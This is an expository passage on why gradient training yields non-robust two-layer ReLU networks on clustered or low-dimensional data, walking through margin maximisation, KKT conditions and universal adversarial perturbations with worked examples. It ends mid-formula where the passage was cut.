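# Why gradient training finds non-robust ReLU networks on clustered or low-dimensional data, and what initialisation scale and weight penalties change

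## The setting: ReLU networks, small perturbations and how robust a network could be

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that differs very little from an ordinary one but receives a different, wrong label. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples for neural networks that recognised objects in new images well. They searched for the pixel changes that most increased the prediction error, and found changes too faint for a person to notice that altered the network's answer. Despite much later work on attacks and defences, imperceptible changes still fool models with high test accuracy, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Researchers also disagree about the cause. One early proposal was that networks are too linear in high-dimensional spaces. A rival explanation is that the decision boundary,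 the surface on which the predicted label changes, tilts so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

Researchers have proved theorems about a simple family of networks, two-layer ReLU networks, trained on inputs that either fall into well-separated clusters or lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which is a flat slice through the space of all possible inputs. In both cases, gradient descent can produce a network that labels its data correctly but whose labels flip after a small change to the input, even though a far more robust network is possible for the same data.

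### The network and its training

A two-layer ReLU network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes

N(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_m·max(0, w_m·x + b_m).

Each of the m terms is a neuron. It multiplies the coordinates of x by its weights w_j, adds the products and a bias b_j, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This cut-off is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output weight v_j determines whether the neuron raises or lowers N(x), whose sign is the predicted label, +1 or −1.

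Three neurons are enough for a worked example. Let d = 4 and

N(x) = max(0, x₁ − 1) + max(0, x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₃ − 1).

The training inputs are A = (2, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0, 2, 0, 0), both with label +1, and C = (0, 0, 2, 0) with label −1. At A the first neuron outputs 2 − 1 = 1, and the other two output zero because 0 − 1 is negative, so N(A) = 1. Similarly, N(B) = 1 and N(C) = −1.

Training needs a measure of error that varies smoothly with the output. The two usual choices depend on q = y·N(x), the output times the correct label y. This product is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The exponential loss is e^(−q) and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−q)). At A, where q = 1, they are 0.37 and 0.31. Neither loss reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights after every prediction is right.

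Gradient descent lowers the total loss in small steps. Each step subtracts from every weight the step size times the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The example uses the exponential loss, summed over the three inputs, and a step size of 0.1. Only A activates the first neuron, so the first step adds 0.1 × 0.37 × A to w₁, which goes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to about (1.07, 0, 0, 0). The bias rises from −1 to −0.96 and the output weight from 1 to 1.04. The output at A is now about 1.23. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random portion of the data.

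The starting weights are random, with a standard deviation β called the initialisation scale. For d-dimensional inputs, the standard choice of β is about 1/√d, which gives w_j·x a standard deviation of about 1 when x has length √d. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, start from these weights, leave out the biases, keep the v_j fixed and train the w_j. In the work on clustered data, all the parameters are trained.

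For convenience, many of the proofs replace gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights θ follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) for the loss L. (At the kink of the ReLU, where the derivative does not exist, they use a generalised derivative.) Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two neurons trained on two points, −1 and 1 on a line. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient flow moves the decision boundary towards 0, its best position. Gradient descent has the same limit, but for almost every initialisation the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t in the number of steps t, so halving the distance left after t steps takes about t² steps in total. A result about the limit of gradient flow may therefore describe a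 network that gradient descent never reaches in practice.

### Perturbations and the √d scale

An adversarial perturbation at x is a vector z for which N(x + z) and N(x) have opposite signs. We measure its size by its Euclidean length ‖z‖. The robust radius at x is the length of the shortest such z. Multiplying all the weights and biases of a network by the same positive number rescales its output without changing any signs, so the overall size of the weights does not affect the robust radius.

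In the example, we can find the radius at A by hand. For the output to be negative, the third neuron has to contribute more than the first. If the perturbation lowers the first coordinate by a and raises the third by b, this requires a + b > 2. The shortest perturbation that reaches a + b = 2 is a = b = 1, which has length √2. It leads to the point (1, 0, 1, 0), where the output is zero, and any further step in the same direction makes it negative. This point is the midpoint between A and C. Since A and C have different labels, any label a classifier gives the midpoint differs from one of theirs. No classifier can therefore have a radius above √2 at both points, so this network is as robust there as possible.

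The same reasoning sets the scale for large d. An input whose coordinates are of order 1 has length about √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit from MNIST and 55 for a small photograph from CIFAR-10, with its 3,072 colour values. Two inputs of length √d are at most 2√d apart, and √(2d) apart if they are at right angles. A perturbation of order √d can therefore turn an input into one from the other class, so a robust radius of order √d is the best one can hope for, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) note in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) found that much smaller perturbations, of length about ‖x‖/√d, can flip the output of untrained random networks. For an input of length √d, this is of order 1.

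"Order" refers to growth with d and ignores constant factors. A network with radius √d/8 counts as robust, and one with radius d^(1/4) does not, because d^(1/4) becomes negligible compared with √d as d grows. At a particular d, the constants may matter more than the exponents. For example, when d = 784, √d/8 is 3.5 and d^(1/4) is 5.3.

Some papers use inputs of length 1, and their distances must be multiplied by √d to convert them to the scale where inputs have length √d. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, consider K clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Each cluster is a group of inputs that share a label, its centre is their mean, and several clusters may have the same label. They compare two classifiers, with critical radii of 1/√K and √2/2, which become √(d/K) and √(d/2) on the √d scale. With d = 784 and K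 = 16, these are 7 and about 20. The larger radius is half the distance between two centres, the same ceiling as in the example with A and C.

### Why the data must be well separated

If two inputs with opposite labels lie close together, no training method can make a classifier robust at both, because by the midpoint argument at least one of them has a radius of at most half the distance between them. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, give this as their reason for studying clusters that lie far apart. A lack of robustness can be attributed to training only if a robust classifier exists.

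Separation is also sufficient for some robust classifier to exist. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on all the data and has a radius of at least r. With two classes, this classifier assigns x to the nearer class. An input from the positive class is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so its own class is still nearer. The paper also measured the separation in four image collections, defining distance as the largest change to any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest differently labelled training images were 0.737 apart in MNIST and 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10, compared with typical attack sizes of 0.1 and 0.031. These figures do not convert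 directly into Euclidean distances, but they are evidence against the classes in these collections overlapping.

A classifier that measures distances to whole classes is not a two-layer ReLU network, and the complaint against training is stronger if a robust network of the same kind exists. Vardi and colleagues write one down. Suppose that all training inputs have length √d and that the dot product of any two is at most c·d in absolute value, for some constant c below 1. Give each training point x_j its own neuron, with

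w_j = 2x_j / (d(1 − c)), b_j = −(1 + c)/(1 − c), v_j = y_j.

At x_j, the sum inside its own neuron is exactly 1, and the sum inside every other neuron is at most −1. Each weight vector has length 2/(√d(1 − c)), so a perturbation of length (1 − c)√d/4 shifts any of these sums by at most ½. The point's own neuron therefore stays on, the others stay off, and the sign of the output does not change. The three-neuron network above is this construction with c = 0 and d = 4, which guarantees a radius of 0.5, well below the true √2. For random points on the sphere of radius √d, c = ½ works with probability close to 1 if the number of points grows no faster than a power of d, and the guaranteed radius is then √d/8.

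### Training points and new points

This construction is robust at its training points, but that does not guarantee robustness at new inputs. If a new input's dot product with every training point is also at most c·d, all the neurons stay off and the output is zero, so the network makes no prediction. In the example, (0, 0, 0, 2) is such an input.

Robustness should be easier to achieve at training points than at new ones, as Vardi and colleagues remark, so a negative result is stronger if it shows that a network is non-robust even at its training points. Most practical applications, however, need robustness at new inputs. Frei and colleagues therefore define robustness by a radius that holds with probability approaching 1 for a fresh draw from the distribution that produced the training data. For clustered data, they build a network that meets this definition, using one neuron per cluster,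 with weights 4μ_j/d for the centre μ_j and bias −2. Its radius at new inputs exceeds √d/8 with high probability once d is large enough. Because each neuron now covers a whole cluster rather than a single training point, new inputs from that cluster activate it too.

### Perturbations inside and outside the data subspace

A perturbation's direction matters as well as its length. Suppose that all the data lie in a linear subspace P, the data subspace. A perturbation within P can move an input towards the other class, and if it goes far enough, the label should change. An off-subspace perturbation z is orthogonal to P. It moves an input x in P away from all the data at once because, by Pythagoras, the squared distance from x + z to any data point x′ is ‖x − x′‖² + ‖z‖². Melamed and colleagues conclude that an off-subspace perturbation should not change the label, however long it is.

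In the three-neuron example, the data subspace consists of the inputs whose fourth coordinate is zero. Changing the third neuron's weights from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 5) leaves the outputs at A, B and C unchanged, because their fourth coordinates are zero. But if we add (0, 0, 0, t) to A, the third neuron outputs 5t − 1 once t exceeds 0.2, and the network's total output is negative for t just above 0.4. The weight change has therefore reduced the radius at A from √2 to at most 0.4. The same perturbation flips the output at B. A direction that flips the output at many inputs, up to changes in its sign and size, is called a universal perturbation.

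Real images do not lie exactly in a linear subspace, but much of their variation lies close to one. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 of 784 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, and 98 of 3,072 account for 90% in CIFAR-10. Other researchers speak of a data manifold, which may be curved. Haldar, Xing and Song (*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2024) note that an on-manifold perturbation that changes the network's classification tends to change a person's too, whereas an off-manifold one leaves a digit that anyone can still read. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, 2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that a search confined to the manifold finds others. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*,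 2021) split perturbations of digits into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. In one attack on an 8, the small on-manifold part darkened strokes to open the loops and make a 2, while the large off-manifold part was hard to interpret.

### Why suspicion falls on the training algorithm

If the classes are far apart and a robust two-layer ReLU network exists, any fragility in a trained network must come from how training selects one of the many networks that fit the data, since neither the data nor the limits of the architecture can explain it.

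The existence of a robust classifier does not by itself show that the training algorithm is at fault for not finding one, because a robust classifier may be impossible to learn from the available examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this can happen. For any training set size, there is a family of distributions on which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate linear classifier is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family.

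For clustered data, Frei and colleagues compare the network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. If the members of each cluster lie within a distance of order 1 of its centre, the nearest-neighbour rule, given the same training set, classifies new inputs correctly and has a radius of order √d. The training examples therefore contain enough information for a robust classifier, and a very simple learner can find one.

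What remains is called implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data. Min and Vidal count the choice of architecture as part of the algorithm, along with the optimisation method. That seems right, since gradient flow may lead to different solutions when the activation function changes.

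## Why the largest margin is not the greatest robustness

The implicit bias of gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks is partly understood. Once the network classifies every training point correctly and the loss is small enough, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. In a linear classifier, the largest margin puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the data. In a ReLU network, the margin is measured relative to the size of the weights, and a network with a large margin can still have a decision boundary very close to every training point.

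### The maximum-margin theorem

The theorem covers homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any positive number a multiplies its output by a^L, where L is fixed. For the two-layer ReLU network, L = 2, because max(0, w_j·x + b_j) and v_j each contribute one factor of a. An output bias would break this property because it would be multiplied by a, not a^2.

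Let θ be the list of all weights and biases, and ‖θ‖ its Euclidean length. Scaling up θ scales up every output, so a comparison of margins makes sense only at equal norm. The parameter-space margin is therefore

γ(θ) = min_i y_i N(x_i) / ‖θ‖²,

the smallest correct-label output divided by the squared norm. The three-neuron network of the previous section has nine nonzero parameters, all 1 or −1, so ‖θ‖² = 9. Its correct-label output is 1 at each training point, which gives γ = 1/9.

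Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved the main part of the theorem, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, completed it. Suppose that at some moment the total loss falls below 1 for the exponential loss, or below ln 2 for the logistic loss. A single point with output 0 would already contribute that much, so every point must be on the correct side. From then on, the loss tends to zero, ‖θ‖ tends to infinity, and θ/‖θ‖ converges to the direction of a KKT point of the problem

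minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

This is equivalent to maximising the margin. We can rescale any θ that classifies the data correctly so that its smallest correct-label output is 1, and its squared norm is then 1/γ. The direction with the largest margin therefore gives the smallest norm.

The bias comes from the shape of the loss. Late in training, the points with the smallest output dominate the exponential loss, which is then roughly e^(−γ‖θ‖²). This loss falls when θ grows longer or turns towards a larger γ. Lyu and Li tracked a smoothed margin, ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖², which differs from γ by at most (ln n)/‖θ‖² for n training points. They proved that under gradient flow the smoothed margin never decreases, and that it strictly increases whenever the direction of θ is changing. It converges because it cannot exceed the largest possible margin.

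The direction of the weights, θ/‖θ‖, can keep changing even as the margin converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for networks built from the usual layers by proving that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Neither result covers gradient descent with finite steps on ReLU networks, because of the kink in the ReLU. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, closed much of this gap. They showed that with a constant step size, even with random batches, the direction approaches the set of KKT points, provided that the margin stays above some positive value late in training.

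### What the KKT conditions require

The KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions extend the rule that the derivative vanishes at a minimum to problems with constraints. Here they require a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each training point, with λ_i = 0 unless y_i N(x_i) is exactly 1, such that for every neuron j

w_j = v_j · Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i

b_j = v_j · Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij.

The number s_ij is 1 if neuron j is on at x_i and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input is zero, s_ij can be anything from 0 to 1. Combining these two equations with a similar one for v_j gives v_j² = ‖w_j‖² + b_j², so the two layers are balanced.

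According to the equation for w_j, each weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, and only points that attain the margin exactly can appear in it. Each point enters the sum with the sign of its label if the neuron's output weight is positive, and with the opposite sign if the output weight is negative.

If a neuron is on only at training points whose label matches the sign of v_j, no term in the equation for b_j is negative, so b_j cannot be negative either. But the robust network of the previous section has one neuron per training point and needs negative biases to keep each neuron off at all the other points. That network is therefore not a KKT point, and gradient flow cannot converge to its direction.

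### A KKT point can be far from the optimum

Every optimum of the problem is a KKT point, but a KKT point need not be an optimum, because the constraints are not convex. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two neurons, no biases and two training points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose that initially the first neuron is on at both points, with a positive output weight, and the second is off at both. The second neuron receives no gradient and never changes, while the first grows and turns until it points straight up, between the two training points. After rescaling, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, with zeros for the other neuron, so ½‖θ‖² = 4.

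The norm would be smaller if each point had its own neuron. A neuron aligned with one point outputs zero at the other, and the two neurons together need only ½‖θ‖² ≈ 1.94. The limit is not even a local optimum, since an arbitrarily small change that brings the idle neuron into use reduces the norm. Standard random initialisation produces such a start with positive probability, and the ratio between the two norms grows without bound as the points approach opposite directions. The same paper proves that the limit of a two-layer ReLU network is a local optimum if no neuron's input is exactly zero at any training point, but it may still not be the global optimum.

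A proof that the maximum-margin network is non-robust would therefore not settle what gradient flow finds. The proof has to cover all KKT points.

### What a growing margin does for robustness

The margin bounds robustness only from below. If a network's output changes by at most β per unit of distance, a point whose correct-label output is q lies at least q/β from the decision boundary. For fully connected ReLU networks scaled to ‖θ‖ = 1, β is at most 1, so the margin γ is a lower bound on the robust radius at the training points. Lyu and Li concluded from this that training for longer might improve robustness.

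They tested this on MNIST with a convolutional network, raising the learning rate as the loss fell. After 38 epochs (passes through the training set), the loss was about 10⁻¹⁰ and the normalised margin was 5.65 × 10⁻⁵. After 10,000 epochs, the loss was about 10⁻⁸⁸² and the margin was 21 times larger. Longer training increased the share of images that withstood perturbations of a given Euclidean size, on both training and test data. But between epochs 935 and 10,000, the margin more than doubled, while robustness at some perturbation sizes improved little or not at all.

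Without the rising learning rate, such a test would be impractical, because the norm of a two-layer network's weights grows only like √(ln t) with training time t. Slow weight growth also delays the decision boundary's convergence in the two-neuron network that Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed. The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where the numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights and the denominator grows like ln t. If the biases start at zero, the boundary begins in the best position, moves away while the two neurons learn at different speeds, and then slowly returns. For about a tenth of the random starts that train successfully, the numerator tends to 1 or more. In those runs, the boundary comes within 0.01 of the best position only once the denominator reaches about 100, which takes roughly e¹⁰⁰ steps.

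In that example, patience would at least be rewarded. On data with many dimensions, the limit itself can be the problem.

### Three networks for the same data

Suppose there are d = 10,000 training points in d dimensions, where x_i is √d = 100 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere, so the points are orthogonal. The first 5,000 have label +1 and the rest −1. Vardi and colleagues (2022) compare two networks on such data, and this section adds a third with only two neurons. All three networks output exactly the correct label, +1 or −1, at every training point.

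- The thresholded network is the robust construction of the previous section, which here has w_j = 2x_j/d, b_j = −1 and v_j = y_j.
- The zero-bias network keeps the same directions but drops the threshold, with w_j = x_j/d, b_j = 0 and v_j = y_j.
- The averaging network has one neuron per class. Each weight vector points along the average of the class, with the value 1/√d = 0.01 in the 5,000 coordinates of that class and zero elsewhere. The biases are zero and the output weights are 1 and −1.

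To compare norms fairly, we first balance the layers. Multiplying w_j and b_j by a positive number and dividing v_j by the same number leaves the function unchanged. With the best choice of that number, neuron j's share of ½‖θ‖² falls to its minimum, |v_j|·√(‖w_j‖² + b_j²). This minimum is about 1 per neuron in the thresholded network, almost all of it due to the bias. It is 0.01 per neuron in the zero-bias network. The two neurons of the averaging network contribute 0.71 each.

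| Network | Neurons | ½‖θ‖² after balancing | Perturbation length that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 10,000 | about 10,000 | 50 |
| Zero-bias | 10,000 | 100 | 1.41 |
| Averaging | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The three networks' order by margin is the reverse of their order by robustness. An L2 penalty would give the same order as the margin, because it penalises the same quantity, ½‖θ‖².

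Each input has one nonzero coordinate, equal to 100. In the thresholded network, a perturbation has to lower that coordinate to 50 before the output reaches zero. To make the output negative, it also has to raise a coordinate of the other class above 50, which brings its total length to 70.7. In the zero-bias network, every neuron of the other class is exactly at its threshold, so a slight increase in its input activates it. Vardi and colleagues add 4/d times the sum of all the points of the other class, a perturbation of length 2.83. It raises the output of each of the 5,000 opposing neurons by only 4/d, but together they change the network's output from 1 to −1. Half of this perturbation brings the output to zero. In the averaging network, changing every coordinate by 0.01 is enough to bring the output to zero.

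By Pythagoras' theorem, a single neuron that averages n points at right angles to one another needs a weight vector √n times as long as a neuron that serves one of them, whereas n separate neurons need n times the length in total. With 5,000 points per class, averaging reduces the total length by a factor of about 71. This reduction disappears when the points lie in nearly opposite directions, as in the example with two training points above.

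The same sharing makes the averaging network fragile. When the output at a training point is fixed at 1, the point's distance to the boundary depends on how steeply the output falls. Near a training point, the thresholded network's output changes by at most 0.02 per unit of distance, because only one short weight vector is active. The averaging network's output can change by 1 per unit, because each weight vector responds to small changes spread over all 5,000 coordinates of its class.

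These networks are illustrations and have not been proved to be limits of training. If training includes the biases, none of the three is a KKT point, because each weight vector combines only points with the neuron's own label and the KKT equation would therefore require a positive bias. The averaging network becomes a KKT point after a small adjustment that gives each neuron the value 0.0075 in the coordinates of its own class, −0.0025 in those of the other class, and a bias of ¼. ½‖θ‖² then falls to 1.22, and the output still reaches zero at distance 1. However, gradient flow may not converge to this KKT point, and there may be others.

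### The theorem of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir

For smaller sets of nearly orthogonal points, Vardi and colleagues proved that every KKT point is non-robust. Suppose there are m training points of length √d. Let p be the largest dot product, in absolute value, between two different points, and let c now be the share of the rarer label. The theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Then, for any two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, there is a single vector

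z = η · Σ_i y_i x_i, with η > 0 and length of order √(d/(c²m)),

such that N(x_i − z) ≤ −1 at every point with label +1, and N(x_i + z) ≥ 1 at every point with label −1. The theorem makes no assumption about the number of neurons or the starting weights, and the KKT point need not be an optimum.

Two cases show how long the perturbation is when both labels are common. If all dot products between different points are of order 1 and m is proportional to d, the perturbation has length of order 1. If the points are uniformly random on the sphere, the dot products are at most √d up to logarithmic factors. The theorem then allows about √d points, and the perturbation has length about d^(1/4), again up to logarithmic factors. In both cases, the robust construction from the previous section guarantees a radius of order √d for the same points.

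The final line of the proof bounds the length of z by 18√(2d)/(c√m). For d = 10,000 with 3,332 orthogonal points, half of each label, this bound is 88, close to the input length of 100. The step sizes used earlier in the proof give a much smaller bound for this case, about 8.7, whereas the robust construction guarantees robustness to perturbations of length up to 25. For random points at the same d, the condition allows only about a dozen points, and both bounds on z then exceed the input length. The theorem therefore describes how the perturbation scales as d grows, but the evidence for random data of moderate dimension has to come from experiments.

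### The proof in three steps

The idea is simplest if every output weight v_j is 1 or −1, as in the outline by Vardi and colleagues. We call neuron j positive or negative according to the sign of v_j. Let a_qj = λ_q s_qj be the amount of the point x_q in neuron j, so that w_j = v_j · Σ_q a_qj y_q x_q.

**All points attain the margin.** Suppose that some point x_i had a correct-label output above 1. Its multiplier λ_i would be zero, and no neuron would contain it. Its output would come only from its overlaps with the other points, each of which is at most p + 1 once we count the bias. For at most m such small overlaps to produce an output above 1, some point x_r must have a large total amount α in the neurons of one sign, with α > 1/(m(p + 1)) ≥ 3/(d + 1). But x_r overlaps with itself by d + 1. Its own correct-label output is therefore at least α(d + 1 − 2m(p + 1)), which is at least α(d +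 1)/3 and so exceeds 1. That forces λ_r = 0 and hence α = 0, a contradiction. (A separate argument excludes the case where the label of x_r does not match those neurons.)

**Neurons of the same label do not gain.** Let u be the sum of all y_l x_l, and move a point x_i with label +1 to x_i − ηu. For a positive neuron,

w_j·u = Σ_q a_qj · (d + Σ_{l≠q} y_q y_l x_q·x_l) ≥ (d − mp) · Σ_q a_qj.

d appears with a plus sign for every training point, whatever its label, because y_q occurs once in the neuron and once in u, and y_q² = 1. The condition on m makes d − mp positive, so moving against u cannot increase the input of any positive neuron.

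**Neurons of the opposite label switch on.** By the same calculation, the move raises the input of each negative neuron by at least η(d − mp)·Σ_q a_qj. A neuron whose input was far below zero would stay off, and the robust construction relies on this. At a KKT point, however, the weight vector of a neuron that is off at x_i has no x_i term, so only the small overlaps with other points can hold its input below zero, and the input is at least −(p + 1)·Σ_q a_qj. A first stretch of the move, η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp), therefore brings every negative neuron up to its threshold. A second stretch, η₂, raises their combined output by 2, which takes N from 1 to −1 or below.

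The last step is to show that the second stretch is short. The total amount of training data in the negative neurons must be at least of order cm/d, since otherwise the points with label −1 would not reach an output of −1. This allows η₁ + η₂ to be of order 1/(cm). Because the points are nearly orthogonal, u has a length of about √(md). Multiplying this length by η₁ + η₂ gives √(d/m)/c, the length in the theorem. More training points make the perturbation shorter because their effects on the output add up in proportion to m, while the length of their sum grows only like √m.

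### One perturbation for all points and all networks

The vector z is a universal perturbation because every neuron at a KKT point is a sum of training points weighted by their labels. As a result, u has a large dot product with every neuron, positive for positive neurons and negative for negative ones. The point under attack hardly matters, except for the small overlaps that determine how far below its threshold a neuron can be.

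The perturbation also transfers between networks. Its direction and a sufficient length depend only on the training data, through the points, their labels, d, m, p and c. Two networks with different widths and starting weights, each trained to its limit on the same data, are therefore vulnerable to the same vector, and an attacker who has the data can compute it without seeing either network. Universal perturbations and transfer between models are well known from experiments with larger networks. The theorem gives a mechanism for them in two-layer networks that share a training set, but it does not cover networks trained on separate samples.

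### Larger training sets

The limit on m excludes most realistic datasets, and also clusters, whose members have large dot products with each other. A corollary relaxes both restrictions. Points with an output above the margin have a multiplier of zero and drop out of the KKT equations, so only the points exactly on the margin must have length √d, satisfy the limit on m and include a sufficient share of each label. There can be any number of other points, and they can be clustered and vary in length. However, the guarantee then covers only the points on the margin, which cannot be identified before training. For clustered data, Frei and colleagues obtained a result that avoids this difficulty and also covers new inputs.

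Vardi and colleagues tested larger training sets. They drew points at random from the sphere of radius √d, for d from 100 to 1,000, and gave them random labels. They used d⁰·⁵, d⁰·⁸, d, d¹·² or d¹·⁵ points, or about 32 to 31,600 at d = 1,000. They trained networks of width 1,000 with the exponential loss, raising the learning rate by a tenth every 100 iterations, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Since training never reaches the limit exactly, they counted a point as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest. They then measured how far they had to move these points along z to flip all their predicted labels at once.

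The required perturbation was much shorter than √d in every setting, including those far outside the theorem's range. With √d training points, all were on the margin, as expected from the proof. With more points, at least 92% were on the margin, so a single short vector flipped the predicted class of nearly every training point. In further runs with as many points as dimensions, the perturbation size was almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000.

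These results support the paper's conjecture that the limit on m is mostly an artefact of the proof, but they are weaker evidence that training causes the lack of robustness in the largest runs. The robust construction needs one neuron per point, so a network of width 1,000 is too narrow for it when there are 31,600 points, and no one has shown that a robust network of that width exists for those data. The comparison with the robust construction is sound where the width is at least the number of points, as in many of the runs with equal numbers of points and dimensions. Because the labels were random, the networks had nothing to learn beyond the training set, so neither these experiments nor the theorem shows how robust a trained network is at new inputs.

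## Clustered data: correct on new examples, flipped by one shared perturbation

Frei and colleagues studied robustness at new inputs using data that form clusters, with one label for each cluster. They proved that gradient flow on such data leads to two-layer ReLU networks that classify almost every new input correctly. They also proved that a single vector, much shorter than √d when there are many clusters, flips the output at almost every new input.

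### The cluster distribution

There are k clusters with centres μ_1, …, μ_k, all of length √d, and cluster q has the fixed label y_q. An input is x = μ_q + ξ, where every cluster is equally likely and the coordinates of the noise ξ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ ≤ 1. The noise has length about σ√d. At σ = 1/√d, inputs are at distance about 1 from their centre. At σ = 1, the noise is about as long as the centre, but the clusters remain distinct. If the centres are orthogonal, two inputs from the same cluster are then about 1.4√d apart, and two inputs from different clusters are about 2√d apart.

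Let p be the largest dot product, in absolute value, between two different centres. The theorems require

k ≤ (d − Δ + 1) / (10(p + Δ + 1)), where Δ = 4σ√d ln d.

Δ is an allowance for noise. With high probability, the dot product of two inputs is at least d − Δ if they come from the same cluster, and at most p + Δ in absolute value if they come from different clusters. The condition therefore makes an input's overlap with its own cluster at least about ten times the sum of its overlaps with all the other clusters.

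This condition has the same form as the one in Vardi and colleagues' theorem from the previous section, but it limits the number of clusters rather than the number of training points. Each cluster can contribute many examples, so the training set may be far larger than d. As σ tends to zero, each cluster shrinks to a point and the earlier theorem becomes a special case. Frei and colleagues note that the proofs also work with non-Gaussian noise of similar size and with centres of roughly, rather than exactly, equal length.

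### Why the trained network is accurate

If the training set has n ≥ k ln² d examples, then with high probability over the choice of examples, every KKT point of the maximum-margin problem classifies a new input correctly with probability close to 1. For d = 10,000 and k = 26, about 2,200 examples are enough, and the bound on the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁴. No method could achieve this with many fewer than k examples, because the training set doesn't determine the label of a cluster that does not appear in it. The ln² d factor ensures that, with high probability, every cluster appears.

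The width of the network plays no role, even if it has far more weights than there are examples. To see why, recall that at a KKT point each weight vector w_j is a weighted sum of training points. For each cluster q, let

T_q = Σ v_j² λ_i s_ij,

where the sum runs over all neurons j with positive output weight and all training points i in the cluster. One factor v_j comes from the formula for w_j, the other from the multiplication by v_j in the output. T_q measures how strongly the positive neurons, taken together, respond to cluster q. Whether ten neurons or ten thousand share this response makes no difference to the total.

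The proof confines T_q to a narrow range for every positive cluster. Suppose first that the largest total, T, belonged to a positive cluster and exceeded 1.25/(d − Δ + 1). The cluster would have a training point with output exactly 1, because only points on the margin have nonzero multipliers. But the cluster itself would contribute at least T(d − Δ + 1) to that output, and the other clusters could cancel at most a fifth of this. The output would be above 1, which is a contradiction. (A separate argument excludes a negative cluster with the largest total.)

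For the lower bound, each training point in a positive cluster needs an output of at least 1. The other clusters supply at most ⅛, so the point's own cluster must supply at least ⅞. The dot products between the point and members of its cluster are at most 3d + Δ, so T_q is at least 0.875/(3d + Δ + 1). Together with the condition on k, these bounds put every positive cluster's total between about 0.29/d and 1.31/d. The same holds for negative clusters and negative neurons.

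So every cluster contributes to the network, and none dominates. A new input from a positive cluster has a large dot product with that cluster's training points and small dot products with all the others. Adding up the contributions gives an output between 0.02 and 2. Unlike the proof for nearly orthogonal training points, this proof does not need every training point to lie on the margin.

### The robust network for the same clusters

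The robust network from the first section has one neuron per cluster, with weights 4μ_q/d, bias −2 and output weight y_q. Neuron q has input 4 − 2 = 2 at its own centre and −2 at any centre orthogonal to it. Noise changes this input by a random amount with standard deviation 4σ/√d, which is 0.04 for d = 10,000 and σ = 1, so exactly one neuron is on at a typical input. A perturbation of length √d/8 changes each neuron's input by at most ½, which is too little to switch any neuron on or off.

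For orthogonal centres, this guarantee understates the actual robustness. As in the three-neuron example, the shortest perturbation that changes the sign goes halfway to a centre with the other label, a distance of √(d/2), or 71 for d = 10,000. This is about the most any classifier can achieve. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that for every classifier, perturbations of length √(d/2) cause errors on at least a fraction c of all inputs, where c is the share of clusters with the rarer label.

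The same paper shows that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on these data. Given the true centres, the most accurate classifier sums exp(μ_q·x/σ²) over the positive clusters, subtracts the same sum over the negative ones, and takes the sign of the result. The largest term usually outweighs the rest, so the classifier usually chooses the label of the nearest centre. The classifier's radius is smaller than √(d/2) only by an amount of order √σ·d^(1/4), which becomes negligible relative to √d as d grows.

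### One direction that flips almost every input

The theorem on robustness covers the same KKT points as the theorem on accuracy, from the same number of examples. With high probability over the training set, there is a vector

z = η · Σ_q y_q μ_q, with η > 0 and length of order √(d/(c²k)),

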